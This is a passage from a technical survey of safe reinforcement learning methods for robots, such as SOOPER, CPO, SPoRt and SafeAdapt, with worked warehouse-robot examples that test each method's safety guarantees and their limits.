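With ActSafe or SBSRL, the robot checks a policy before running it. If a robot has a *fallback*, a conservative policy that can take over mid-round, it can start a round with a policy that has not passed this check, provided it switches to the fallback in time. The difficulty is recognising the last moment at which switching still keeps the round within budget.

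### SOOPER's switching rule

Wendl and colleagues count costs with a discount factor γ slightly below 1, so that a cost at step t has weight $\gamma^t$. Before each action, SOOPER adds the discounted cost of the round so far to a pessimistic estimate of the remaining cost. The estimate assumes that the robot takes the proposed action and then follows the fallback. The new policy acts only if

$$\sum_{k=0}^{t-1}\gamma^k c(s_k,a_k)+\gamma^t\,Q_n(s_t,a_t)<d$$

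where $a_t$ is the action that the new policy proposes and $Q_n$ is the pessimistic estimate in episode n. Otherwise the fallback takes over and, in the version that Wendl and colleagues analyse, keeps control until the round ends.

In an example with γ = 0.99 and a budget of 25, the discounted cost so far at step 50 is 14 and the pessimistic estimate is 16. Since $0.99^{50}$ ≈ 0.605, the total is 14 + 0.605 × 16 = 23.7 and the new policy acts. By step 60, the cost so far has risen to 17 and the estimate is 15. The total is 17 + 0.547 × 15 = 25.2, so the fallback takes over. The robot can still stay within the budget, because the 25.2 includes the proposed action that it has just rejected, and the test at step 59 already included a handover at step 60.

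If a round incurs little cost early on, more of the budget is left for later. The new policy can therefore visit states that the fallback would avoid, as long as the fallback could handle them at an acceptable cost.

Discounting allows more near-collisions within the same budget. If a robot has near-collisions at a steady rate through a 100-step round, a discounted total of 25 corresponds to about 39 actual near-collisions. To be sure of at most 25 actual near-collisions, the warehouse would have to set the discounted budget at about 9.

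SOOPER computes $Q_n$ from the best-estimate model and adds a penalty for uncertainty at every step, instead of searching for the worst model in the confidence set. The proof requires a large penalty. With four state variables, a confidence factor β of 2, a noise level of 0.1 and a maximum cost of 1 per step, it is 5,940 times the model's uncertainty. For a fallback whose true cost is 18, the pessimistic estimate then stays below 25 only if the uncertainty averages less than about 0.00001 per step. In practice, engineers can tune the penalty. On a cart-pole task, Wendl and colleagues found that larger penalties made the robot keep to its limit more reliably and reduced its reward only a little.

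### What the safety theorem covers

The safety theorem is the 1 − δ guarantee described earlier, that the expected cost stays within budget in every episode, with costs now discounted. It assumes the following:

- The random disturbances are Gaussian.
- The dynamics, reward and cost change only gradually from one state or action to the next, and engineers know the limits on how fast.
- Engineers know a bound on the norm of the dynamics, and the confidence set contains the true dynamics in every episode.
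- The fallback meets the budget under every model in the initial confidence set. From every state, its expected future cost is no higher than that of the best safe policy.

The last assumption is hard to satisfy because the new policy may hand over control in a state the fallback would never have reached. For example, a controller that drives slowly along an empty aisle may be useless to a robot already moving fast among people. If the model's estimated uncertainty about the fallback's performance there is appropriately high, the penalty raises $Q_n$ and the handover happens earlier, but if its predictions are wrong and its estimated uncertainty is low, the handover happens too late.

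One step of the proof also seems to fail when outcomes are random. It bounds the cost of handing over to the fallback by averaging over every situation the last action could have led to, but the robot hands over only in the worse ones. Suppose the next action leads to dry or wet floor with equal probability, and the round's total cost would be 20 if the fallback took over on dry floor and 28 if it took over on wet floor. The average is 24, so the rule allows the action. On wet floor, the fallback takes over and the round costs 28. On dry floor, the new policy continues and may use up the slack until the total reaches 24. The average is then 26, which exceeds the budget of 24.

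The estimate was below 25 just before the last action, so the excess cannot be larger than what bad luck can add in a single step. Engineers could allow for it with a small margin. The same effect explains why the fallback has to keep control once it has taken over. If the new policy could return whenever the fallback had a lucky stretch, it would take extra risk each time, and the good luck would no longer offset the bad.

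### Learning to need the fallback less

SOOPER trains the new policy inside its learned model. Each simulated round ends when the switching rule would call the fallback. The learner then receives a final reward equal to the least the fallback could earn from there under any model in the confidence set.

Suppose one plan delivers 9 bins before triggering a handover to the fallback, which is sure to deliver 3 more. Another plan delivers 14 bins without a handover. Without discounting, the plans score 12 and 14, so training favors the second. If the fallback delivers only 8 bins in a full round, even the first plan improves on it. An ordinary learning algorithm can therefore train the policy without handling the constraint separately.

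The algorithm adds the uncertainty bonus to the reward at each step. In the coated-floor example, the robot never took a safe but slow detour that delivered 10 bins, because its usual route delivered 16. A bonus worth more than 6 bins makes the detour the better choice. Data from the detour reduce the uncertainty and therefore the penalty in $Q_n$, so the new policy can act for longer before a handover and collect data farther away. The set of policies that can run without interruption therefore grows while the robot delivers bins.

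The second theorem concerns regret. Under the same assumptions, and if the best safe policy costs strictly less than the budget, the regret over N episodes is at most of order

$$\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt{N}$$

where Γ is the most that the data gathered by then could reveal about the dynamics. As the uncertainty shrinks, the switching rule interrupts good policies less often. But for the average loss per round to shrink towards zero under this bound, Γ must grow more slowly than $N^{1/7}$. That holds for very smooth dynamics and can fail for rougher ones.

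The size of the bonus matters in practice too. On the cart-pole task, regret was lowest at an intermediate value. The agent failed to enlarge its safe region when the bonus was smaller and spent too much time exploring when it was larger.

### SOOPER in simulation and on a race car

Wendl and colleagues used an ensemble of neural networks in their experiments, so the theorems do not strictly apply. They compared SOOPER with three baselines: SAILR, an older method with a fallback; CRPO, which switches between raising the reward and lowering the cost; and the primal-dual method. All four started from the same policies. On the five simulated tasks with changed physics, only SOOPER stayed within the limit on every task throughout training, and it earned at least as much reward as any baseline that stayed within the limit. Each cost figure was an average over 128 rounds, so individual rounds could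 still have exceeded the limit.

In one of these tasks, the starting policy for a simulated race car came from a model that ignored how tyres interact with the ground, while the true dynamics included it. SOOPER also kept to the limit on all five tasks when random errors of up to 0.25 were added to actions that range from −1 to 1, a kind of disturbance that the theory does not cover.

In a separate test, SOOPER started with a pessimistic policy trained on 2 million recorded steps of a simulated robot moving among hazards. This policy met the limit and earned some reward. SOOPER then improved on it online without exceeding the limit and outperformed all the baselines. On a cart-pole task with camera images of 64 × 64 pixels, SOOPER stayed within the limit and came close to the best possible reward.

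The real race car had to reach a goal behind three tyres while receiving 60 commands a second. In five runs that started from a policy trained in a simulator, SOOPER roughly doubled the reward and kept the measured cost within the limit. As in the race-car experiment with SBSRL, the limit allowed light contact with the tyres. SOOPER also succeeded when the starting policy was trained on 25,000 recorded steps, or about ten minutes of driving.

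SOOPER used its fallback less often as training went on. Without early termination in planning, the agent continued to incur high costs on two tasks because its training did not account for the handovers its plans would trigger. In another test, the robot had to find a goal half as wide as the one it had trained on. A hand-written fallback that simply braked kept the robot safe, but the agent learned more slowly than with SOOPER's trained fallback. Agents that learned their new policy from scratch did not succeed within 200 episodes with either fallback.

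### A fallback that is safe from the start

The fallback does not have to be good everywhere. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, require only that it be safe from the state where each round begins. Their method, SAILR, limits the chance of ever entering a forbidden state. It overrides a proposed action a when

$$\bar Q(s,a)-\bar Q(s,\mu)>\eta$$

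where $\bar Q$ estimates the chance of eventual failure if the fallback μ takes over after the next action. The difference is the extra risk of the proposed action compared with the fallback's own choice, and η is the tolerated amount. The learner experiences an override as the end of the round with a penalty of 1, so it has a reason to avoid overrides.

This test checks each action separately instead of keeping a running total as SOOPER does, so small extra risks can accumulate. With η = 0.001, a hundred actions that each pass could together raise the chance of failure by as much as 10 percentage points.

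SAILR also comes with a guarantee for the new policy running *without* the fallback. If training gets within ε of the best achievable result in the modified problem, the discounted chance of failure satisfies

$$\text{risk(new policy)}\le\text{risk(fallback)}+\varepsilon$$

and the reward falls short of that of the best safe policy by at most

$$\frac{2P}{1-\gamma}+\varepsilon$$

where P is the chance that SAILR would override the best policy at some point. Besides a technical condition on the risk estimates, the proof assumes that forbidden states are permanent and earn no reward.

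With γ = 0.99 and a reward of at most 1 per step, the total discounted reward is at most 100. The first term of the bound is 2 if SAILR would override the best policy in 1% of rounds, but 100 if it would do so in half of them, which makes the bound meaningless. Wendl and colleagues object that no stated condition ensures that overrides become rare as learning proceeds.

The ε in the safety bound is a bigger problem. Coming within 1% of the highest possible total, which is 100, means ε = 1, and adding 1 to a probability leaves no guarantee. To limit the added risk to 1%, training has to come within 0.01 of the best result, and nobody can normally confirm that for a neural network. In simulated robot tasks, SAILR had a small fraction of the unsafe training rounds of standard constrained methods, and the policies it produced could run safely without intervention.

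### Recovery policies learned from failures

Engineers may have no fallback they trust but plenty of recorded accidents. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) use such records in *Recovery RL* to train two networks: a *safety critic*, which estimates the chance of a future violation, and a *recovery policy*, which chooses actions that lower this estimate. The recovery policy takes over whenever the task policy proposes an action whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold. Both networks keep learning online.

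In six simulated tasks, Recovery RL's ratio of task successes to constraint violations was 2 to 20 times that of the next best of five earlier methods. On a physical robot that avoided obstacles using camera images, the ratio was 3 times as high. A higher ratio does not mean that violations stopped. The protection depends on the critic being correct and the recovery policy reducing the risk, neither of which is certain in situations missing from the data.

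The critic also discounts future violations, which can delay the switch. With a discount of 0.9 per step, a collision certain to happen in 20 steps counts as only a 12% risk. If the threshold is 30%, the recovery policy takes over 11 steps before impact, which is too late if the robot needs 15 steps to stop.

*Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to robot arms that keep learning after training on demonstrations. A *world model*, or learned simulator, predicts failures a few steps ahead. The recovery policy learns from demonstrations of how to escape when a failure is near. Li and colleagues freeze both during online learning because failures are too rare to train on. They found that freezing the recovery policy made exploration safer.

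On a real robot arm, their method reduced failures that required human help by 73.1% on average and improved performance by 11.3%. The tasks were pushing fragile objects, avoiding a moving obstacle and kicking a ball without losing it over a boundary. A frozen recovery policy cannot adapt if the improved task policy leads to new kinds of unsafe situations.

Predicting a short time ahead is enough only if the agent can escape danger quickly. The warehouse robot needs 1.33 metres to stop when it is moving at 2 metres per second. If its world model predicts only half a second ahead, it first predicts a crash when the robot is one metre from the wall, which is too late to stop.

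The paper's theorem is about reward and gives no limit on failures. It shows that replacing risky actions speeds up improvement if the recovery policy usually chooses safe actions and safe actions are better for the task on average. The second condition fits a robot arm whose work stops when it breaks something, but it would not fit a warehouse where the quickest route runs close to people.

### Simulating an escape before each action

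If engineers know the machine's dynamics, they can calculate whether an escape will work. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reviews three methods that do this. Each requires a *backup policy*, such as braking, and a set of states where the backup can keep the machine safe indefinitely, such as standing still in a clear spot.

In *model predictive shielding*, the computer simulates running the new policy for one short interval and then switching to the backup. If this path avoids every forbidden state and ends in the final safe set, the new policy acts for that interval. If not, the backup takes over. The backup is safe at that point because it follows a path that already passed the check. As long as the machine starts with a safe backup path and the simulation is exact, it will always have one.

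The shield can interrupt a policy that would have stayed safe. Suppose the robot is approaching a wall at 2 metres per second and plans to turn into a side aisle one metre before it. If the backup brakes in a straight line, the shield starts braking about 1.33 metres from the wall, before the robot can turn. A method called gatekeeper also checks whether the backup could safely take over later. Here, the robot would be in the side aisle with room to stop a second later, so gatekeeper lets it turn. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper lets the new policy run wherever model predictive shielding does. The benefit depends on how far ahead gatekeeper searches.

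The third method, the *backup control barrier function*, adjusts the proposed action instead of choosing between two policies. It finds the action closest to the proposed one that keeps the escape available, which might mean slowing slightly instead of braking hard.

A wrong model undermines all three. Suppose the filter is designed for brakes that slow the robot by 1.5 metres per second every second, but the brakes are worn and slow it by only 1.2. If the robot starts braking 1.33 metres from the wall, it hits the wall at about 0.9 metres per second.

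When the model is learned from data, the filter's safety depends on that data. *CAPSULE* (Narava, Verma et al., 2026) builds a related filter from an ensemble of networks trained on recorded steps, with a margin for uncertainty. The margin averages the networks' estimates of random noise but leaves out how much the networks disagree, so it may stay narrow where recordings are scarce. If no action passes, the filter relaxes the constraint.

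*SAFTER* (Cinun and Hu, 2026) adds a barrier filter to the training of a four-legged robot. The backup policy brings the robot to rest, and the filter checks clearance along 120 laser beams at 20 moments over the next four seconds, or 2,400 checks per decision. The filter combines these checks into a single condition and computes the correction in about 2.5 milliseconds, while a version that keeps them as separate constraints takes 30.5 milliseconds.

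According to the theorem, a robot that starts with a valid escape stays safe and keeps a valid escape at the sampled moments. The theorem assumes that the filter acts continuously, an allowed correction always exists, and a simple model describes the motion correctly. But the actual policy acts ten times a second, and the robot could collide with something between the sampled moments.

These differences can have a large effect on the results. Cinun and Hu tested the trained policies in simulation on three unfamiliar obstacle layouts, each less like the training maps than the last. The table gives the share of runs that reached the goal.

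| Method | Small change | Medium change | Large change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 34.2% | 20.8% | 17.4% |
| Filter that checks only current clearance | 69.0% | 48.4% | 33.8% |
| SAFTER | 98.8% | 88.6% | 61.4% |

Checking for an escape helped on every layout. But every SAFTER run that didn't succeed ended in a collision, a fall or contact with the boundary wall, and 38.6% of its runs on the hardest layout ended this way. On two real obstacle courses, the robot succeeded in 73.3% and 76.7% of runs, with 30 runs on each course.

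### When no action is safe

If someone shoves the robot hard towards a bystander, there may be no safe action left for a filter to choose. In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) train a filter that also handles this case. A safety critic predicts the worst harm that would follow from an action, assuming the best possible behaviour afterwards. The filter changes the proposed action as little as it can while keeping that harm within the safe range. If it cannot keep the harm within that range, it moves towards the action with the least predicted harm.

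FAITH was tested on a simulated humanoid with 29 joints that had to walk without entering protected areas. In 4,096 runs, FAITH was safe 99.95% of the time, compared with 80.37% for an ordinary walking policy trained without a filter, and it earned 97% as much reward as that policy. A hand-designed filter could match FAITH's safety but earned less reward. When the robot was pushed at the start, FAITH was safe in 85.45% of runs and the ordinary policy in 21.53%. After a strong push, the robot would give up its balance and fall away from the protected area.

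With a perfect filter, training for reward alone would find the best safe policy. Zhang and colleagues state that their learned filter has no such guarantee. The critic also needs examples of violations to learn to detect them, so this kind of training belongs in a simulator.

A backup policy can become less safe outside its tested range, as Zhang and colleagues found in a test on a simple moving object. During training, the backup normally controls some of the runs, which gives the critic data on the results of the backup's actions. When they left those runs out, the share of safe runs fell from 100% to about 84%, with large differences between training runs. They suggest that the critic was then judging actions unlike any in its data.

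### Why the new policy is not safe alone

SOOPER's safety guarantee applies to the new policy and the fallback together. Its training doesn't require the new policy to be able to finish a round safely on its own. Suppose the new policy causes 12 near-collisions in the first half of a round and would cause 30 in the second half. If the fallback takes over halfway and causes 8 more, the round has 20 near-collisions. Without the fallback, it would have 42.

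Recovery RL can teach a task policy to rely on the recovery policy. When the recovery policy overrides an action, Recovery RL records the result as if the task policy's proposed action had caused it. Thananjeyan and colleagues do this because the task policy would otherwise never learn what follows from its proposals and might keep repeating unsafe ones. But if the task policy proposes driving at a pillar and the recovery policy steers the robot around it, the task policy learns that driving at pillars works. It will stop proposing such actions only if the recovery policy's interventions reduce its reward.

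Cinun and Hu switched off the filters of their trained policies on familiar maps. SAFTER's failure rate rose from 0.3% to 4.9%. The failure rate of the policy with the simpler filter, which checks only current clearance, rose from 8.0% to 20.7%. SAFTER's policy had learned to leave room for its backup, but it still failed about 16 times as often without its filter.

Rewarding a policy for needing fewer corrections does not reliably solve this. SAFTER's training normally includes such a reward, but when Cinun and Hu removed it, success rose from 61.4% to 76.2% on the hardest layout and fell slightly on the easiest. These tests kept the filter on, so they do not show how the policies would perform without it.

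A warehouse that wants to stop using its fallback therefore has to certify the new policy separately. A long run without handovers is useful evidence, but after 300 rounds without one, the warehouse could conclude with 95% confidence only that the robot needs its fallback in fewer than about 1% of rounds.

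## Updating the policy without leaving the safe region

Warehouse engineers who want to do without a fallback can try to carry safety over from the policy they already trust. Learning changes a policy a little at a time, so if they can limit the harm from each change, they can extend a guarantee from the old policy to the new one. They can place this limit on the next policy's predicted constraint cost, its action probabilities, or its network parameters.

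### Bounding the cost of the next policy

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduced CPO, the algorithm used in the earlier experiments, as the first general method for training neural-network policies that nearly satisfy their constraints after every update.

CPO relies on the *cost advantage* $A_c^{\pi}(s,a)$. This is the extra future cost to expect if the agent takes action a in state s and then returns to policy π, compared with following π throughout. With costs discounted by γ, as in SOOPER, the change in cost from an old policy π to a new policy π′ is exactly

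$$J_c(\pi')-J_c(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi',\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A_c^{\pi}(s,a)\big]$$

The average is over the states that the new policy visits, and nobody has data on those before it runs, so CPO uses the states that the old policy visited. When the policy changes very little, this substitution makes almost no difference. The estimate becomes inaccurate when the new policy reaches states the old one rarely visited, for instance because the robot now takes corners faster and meets people with less room to stop.

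CPO therefore limits how far the policy may move in one update. It measures the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over the states the old policy visits:

$$D(\pi',\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_a \pi'(a|s)\,\ln\frac{\pi'(a|s)}{\pi(a|s)}\Big]$$

If the robot brakes half the time in some state, raising that to 57% is a divergence of about 0.01. The policies within a chosen distance δ of the current one form the *trust region*. From these, CPO picks the policy with the highest predicted reward that also satisfies

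$$J_c(\pi_k)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_k,\,a\sim\pi}\big[A_c^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big]\le d$$

where $\pi_k$ is the policy after k updates. The left side is only a prediction, because it uses the old policy's states. Achiam and colleagues prove that the true cost satisfies

$$J_c(\pi_{k+1})\le d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where ε is the size of the new policy's largest average cost advantage in any state. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the permitted excess is

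$$\frac{0.141\times0.99\times0.1}{0.01^2}\approx 140$$

The budget is 25, so the bound allows an expected cost of 165. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted cost of a round cannot exceed 100, so the bound rules out nothing in this example. Reducing the excess over the budget to 1 without changing ε would require a δ of about 0.0000005.

A stricter version of the update keeps every policy within budget, provided the first one is. It adds the worst possible prediction error to the predicted cost and compares the total with the budget. A robot with a cost of 18 has a margin of 7. If the predicted cost stays at 18, that margin allows a divergence of 0.000025 with the figures above. This is enough to raise a 50% chance of braking to about 50.4%. As the cost approaches the budget, the permitted change shrinks to zero. Achiam and colleagues judged such steps too small for practical use, so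 CPO uses the fixed trust region instead.

### What CPO's approximations lose

CPO cannot solve its update exactly for neural networks because they have too many parameters. Instead, it treats the reward and the cost as linear in the parameters and the divergence as quadratic, and it estimates all three from recent rounds. A line search then shortens the step until the estimated cost and divergence are acceptable.

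The line search uses the same rounds, so it cannot detect that they had unusually few near-collisions by chance. If near-collisions per round have a standard deviation of 20, the average over 100 rounds has a standard error of 2. A policy with a measured average of 24 may well have a true average of 26.

Software can loosen the limits further. The line search in the open-source code documented in OmniSafe's *Constrained Policy Optimization* accepts a divergence of up to 1.5 times the target, which raises the worst-case excess in the example from 140 to 171.

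These errors can leave the policy over budget, sometimes so far over that no policy in the trust region would satisfy the constraint. CPO then ignores the reward and takes a recovery step that only lowers the cost. The robot keeps exceeding its budget until enough of these steps have brought the cost down. *SB-TRPO* (Kanwar, Wagner and Ong, 2025) avoids this all-or-nothing switch by requiring each update to achieve a fixed fraction of the largest possible cost reduction and using the rest of the step to improve reward.

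In simulation, CPO did far better than its bound. Achiam and colleagues trained a point-like robot, a four-legged robot and a humanoid to run in a circle wider than the permitted area. The first two also learned to collect apples among bombs. CPO brought the cost close to the limit and held it there, while a Lagrangian method with the same trust region often overshot or undershot the limit. In the four-legged robot's circle task, the Lagrangian method's cost jumped after about 350 updates, when the robot learned to run. CPO's penalty is less prone to lag behind such changes because CPO recomputes it at every update.

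In most of these tests, CPO added a safety margin by limiting the cost plus a learned estimate of the chance of entering an unsafe state soon. This margin made up for almost all of the approximation error. Without it, CPO only nearly satisfied the constraint.

Holding the cost at the limit also uses up any margin the agent began with. The robot that averages 18 near-collisions per round would drift up to the limit of 25, and if rounds were spread evenly around that average, half would exceed the limit.

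### Raising reward and lowering risk in one step

Hao and colleagues, whose cone-constrained update did well in the braking test, replace the total cost with a risk estimate F that rises before anything goes wrong:

$$F^{\pi}(s)=u(s)+\gamma\,(1-u(s))\,\mathbb{E}\big[F^{\pi}(s')\big]$$

Here s′ is the next state, and u(s) is 0 when s satisfies the constraints and approaches 1 as a violation becomes more severe. F is zero only where the policy will never violate a constraint. With γ = 0.99, a severe crash that is certain to happen in 20 steps gives an F of about 0.82, although the robot has not yet touched anything.

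The update then compares two directions in parameter space, one that raises the reward fastest and one that lowers the risk fastest. Take a network with only two parameters, where the reward direction is (3, 0) and the risk direction is (−1, 1). Their sum, (2, 1), would make the robot less safe, because its inner product with the risk direction is −1. The cone-constrained method first removes from each direction the part that opposes the other:

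$$(3,0)\to(1.5,\,1.5),\qquad(-1,1)\to(0,\,1)$$

Any positively weighted mixture of the two new directions points towards both more reward and less risk. These mixtures form the cone in the method's name. The standard weights give both parts the same length, so a large reward gradient cannot outweigh a small risk gradient. With these weights, the mixture here is about (0.48, 1.16).

Hao and colleagues prove that, when the original directions conflict, such a step raises the reward and lowers the average risk. The proof assumes exact gradients and a step small enough for the curvature of both functions. In practice, engineers estimate the gradients from samples and do not know the curvature.

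The theorem also requires both gradients to be nonzero, so it may not apply to an agent that starts out safe. If the risk is already zero, no direction lowers it, and the algorithm follows the reward alone until some risk appears. A second theorem partly covers this case by showing that once the risk is close to its minimum, it stays within a chosen tolerance of that minimum. But the step size must shrink with the square of that tolerance, and the proof assumes that the risk gradient is never small while the risk is well above its minimum.

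The table compares the method with CPO on four simulated tasks, averaged over the last tenth of training.

| Robot | CPO: violation rate | CPO: reward | Cone-constrained: violation rate | Cone-constrained: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-like | 50.2% | 22.4 | 4.9% | 23.7 |
| Car | 46.9% | 12.7 | 0.5% | 28.6 |
| Four-legged | 4.8% | 25.7 | 0.3% | 25.1 |
| Race car | 26.1% | 17.7 | 4.5% | 13.9 |

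The comparison is somewhat unfair to CPO, which limits the average cost rather than the share of episodes with a violation. But the cone-constrained method violated constraints far less often, and it earned substantially less reward only with the race car. These violation rates are for trained policies. On the first two tasks, the rates fell rapidly early in training, so the first policies were much less safe.

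*SafeMPO* (Mattick, Seuß and Mutschler, 2026) addresses a different weakness. Early in training, an agent does not know where the safe region ends, so jumping straight to a policy that seems to satisfy the constraint is unreliable. SafeMPO first computes an improved policy that is guaranteed to be closer to the safe set, without requiring that a network can represent it. It then trains the network to copy that policy. Mattick and colleagues prove that methods of this kind converge to the safe set, and they report steadier early training and results that match or beat carefully tuned alternatives.

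Convergence does not guarantee that the intermediate policies are safe, so SafeMPO is most attractive when the starting policy is not yet safe. If the warehouse robot's policy is already safe, a copying error in a single update could move it out of the safe set.

### Limiting the probability of every action

CPO averages its distance over states, so a large change in a rare but dangerous state can go unnoticed. Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025), in *SPoRt*, limit the change in every state and for every action:

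$$\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a|s)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(a|s)}\le\alpha$$

With α = 1.1, an action that the base policy takes 10% of the time can rise to at most 11%. An unsafe round is a sequence of actions, and the probability of each action in it can grow by a factor of α. If the base policy violates the constraint in a share $p_{\text{base}}$ of rounds, and a round has T steps, the new policy's share is therefore at most

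$$p_{\text{new}}\le p_{\text{base}}\,\alpha^{T}$$

Suppose $p_{\text{base}}$ is 0.1% and α is 1.1. Over 50 steps, the factor is 117 and the bound is about 12%. Over 100 steps, the factor is nearly 14,000 and the bound exceeds 100%, so it is useless. To keep the bound at 1% over 100 steps, α can be at most 1.023.

The number of updates does not affect the bound, because engineers compare every new policy with the same base policy. In the theorem of Mestres and colleagues, by contrast, each update reduces confidence in the guarantee.

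SPoRt needs no model of the environment, but it needs a value for $p_{\text{base}}$, which engineers get from test rounds. About 3,000 rounds without a violation would establish an upper limit of 0.1% on $p_{\text{base}}$ with 95% confidence, which would take two months at 50 rounds a day. After testing, the starting conditions and the dynamics must stay the same, unless engineers can account for the changes in the ratio.

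At each step, SPoRt replaces the new policy's action distribution with the closest one that satisfies the limit. Cloete and colleagues use Gaussian policies, for which this calculation takes milliseconds. For a single action variable and α = 1.1, the average action can move by only about 9% of the base policy's standard deviation. If the robot's braking command has a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s², its average can move by less than 0.05 m/s². If the base policy always takes the same action in a given state, the new policy must take that action too.

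Cloete and colleagues tested SPoRt on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without entering a hazard. They made each command last ten times as long as usual and limited rounds to 21 steps, because the bound grows quickly with T. From about 10,000 test rounds, they estimated that $p_{\text{base}}$ was no more than 0.9%. With α = 1.12, the bound was 10% and the robot reached the goal 2% sooner. The bound reached 100% when α was around 1.25.

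The actual risk seems to have barely changed over that range. For each value of α, Cloete and colleagues ran 1,000 test rounds and calculated an upper limit on the violation rate, which stayed at about 2.5%. The limit was also 2.5% for the unchanged base policy, because 1,000 rounds give a looser limit than 10,000.

Larger improvements came only where the theoretical bound no longer applied. With α = 100, a robot that had used the restricted policy throughout training reached the goal 14% sooner, and the limit from testing was still about 2.5%. When Cloete and colleagues instead trained a policy without regard to safety and restricted it afterwards, its average path at α = 100 ran through the hazard. An engineer who wants the 14% improvement therefore has to rely on tests, which means running the new policy before knowing that it is safe.

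### Certifying a box of network parameters

An update can also damage behaviour that the agent no longer practises. If the warehouse robot trains on a new delivery route, the updates change the same parameters that keep it out of the battery-charging room on the old one. Researchers call this damage *catastrophic forgetting*. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a standard remedy, penalizes changes to parameters that mattered for the old task. But a strong enough reward on the new task can outweigh the penalty.

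Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SAFEADAPT*, replace the penalty with a hard limit. Their procedure has three steps:

1. List every *safety-critical* state of the old task, meaning every state where at least one action could lead directly to a forbidden state. Record which actions are safe in each.
2. Give each network parameter a range around its current value. Make these ranges as wide as possible while every network within them passes a safety test in every listed state. Together, the ranges form a box in parameter space.
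3. Train on the new task with an ordinary algorithm such as PPO. After each update, move any parameter that has left its range back to the nearest end.

The box contains infinitely many networks, so nobody can test them one by one. *Interval bound propagation* calculates with ranges instead of single values. If a network's output is 2a − b, with a between 0.9 and 1.1 and b between 0.4 and 0.6, the output must lie between 1.2 and 1.8. Repeating this layer by layer gives limits on the score of every action. The limits become looser in deeper networks, which makes the certified box smaller.

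The safety test adds up the probabilities of the safe actions in a state and requires the sum to exceed

$$\frac{M}{1+M}$$

where M is the largest number of safe actions in any listed state. With three safe actions and one unsafe one, the threshold is 75%. The likeliest safe action then has a probability above 25% and the unsafe action has one below 25%, so an agent that always takes its likeliest action takes a safe one. The test is stricter than it needs to be. If the safe actions have probabilities of 40%, 15% and 15%, the likeliest action is safe, but the policy fails.

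Anisimov and colleagues prove that every policy in the box takes a safe action in every listed state, so this holds after every update. The guarantee is certain, with no allowance δ for bad luck, under four assumptions:

- The task has finitely many states and actions, so the list can be complete.
- Every listed state has at least one safe action.
- The starting policy passes the safety test.
- The agent always takes its likeliest action.

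PPO breaks the last assumption during training because it explores by choosing actions at random according to their probabilities. The agent can therefore take an unsafe action that the finished policy would avoid.

The list also covers only the next step, so it can miss states that make a later crash unavoidable. Engineers would have to forbid those states too, which requires knowing how the robot brakes.

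### Safe on the old task, uncertified on the new one

Anisimov and colleagues compared their method with plain fine-tuning and EWC on two small grid games. In Frozen Lake, the agent crosses a 4 × 4 grid without falling into a hole. In the new task, the holes are in different places, and the agent is told which task it is doing. In Poisoned Apple, the agent collects good apples on a 5 × 5 grid and avoids poisoned ones. In the new task, the apples are in different places, and the agent receives no task label. The table gives averages over ten training runs.

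| Game and method | Old task: critical states handled safely | Old task: safe episodes | Old task: reward | New task: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, plain fine-tuning | 88% | 10% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, EWC | 94% | 60% | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Poisoned Apple, plain fine-tuning | 93% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Poisoned Apple, EWC | 93% | 100% | 1.02 | 0.86 |
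| Poisoned Apple, SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |

After plain fine-tuning on Frozen Lake, the agent still acted safely in 88% of the critical states, but only 10% of its episodes were safe. An unsafe action in one state is enough to make most episodes unsafe if the agent usually passes through that state. In Poisoned Apple, the agent also forgot how to act safely in some states, but every episode remained safe, apparently because those states were off its usual path. An evaluation that counted only unsafe episodes would have missed this forgetting.

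SafeAdapt preserved the agent's safety but not its performance on the old Poisoned Apple task, where its reward fell from 1.96 before fine-tuning to 0.91 afterwards. The agent can avoid poisoned apples without collecting the good ones.

On a second set of Frozen Lake maps, Anisimov and colleagues increased the grid from 4 × 4 to 8 × 8. SafeAdapt still handled every critical state of the old task safely, while plain fine-tuning did so in only about half. But SafeAdapt does not guarantee that the box contains a good policy for the new task, and its success rate on that task fell from 100% to 88% on the largest map, where the other two methods still always succeeded.

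A robot with cameras has too many possible states to list. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection* (2025) proposes a related method that estimates a safe region of parameters from data by making small changes to the current parameters, then projects each update onto that region. This method doesn't need a complete list of states, but its safety certificate depends on the samples.

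SafeAdapt's certificate covers only the old task, because the list of dangerous actions comes from that task. In Frozen Lake, the certificate rules out walking into the old holes but not the new ones. If the warehouse robot's new job takes it to a loading dock, every update will still keep it out of the charging room, but any update could send it over the edge of the dock. Engineers who know where the edge is can add driving over it to the list, but the starting policy must then also pass the safety test at the dock before the robot has had any training there.

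## Adding a new policy beside a frozen safe one

SafeAdapt limits how far training can move the parameters of a safe policy. Policy addition freezes those parameters and trains a second network instead. Training then cannot erase what the old network learned, but the robot's safety depends on the rule for choosing between the two networks.

### Freezing the old policy

Zhang, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Policy Expansion for Bridging Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the technique, PEX, for agents that learn from recorded data and then keep learning in use. Such agents often get worse at first because their value estimates fit the recorded data better than the new situations, and a few bad updates can destroy useful behaviour.

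In each state s, the frozen policy proposes an action $a_1$ and the new policy proposes $a_2$. PEX takes action $a_i$ with probability

$$P(i)=\frac{e^{Q(s,a_i)/\alpha}}{e^{Q(s,a_1)/\alpha}+e^{Q(s,a_2)/\alpha}}$$

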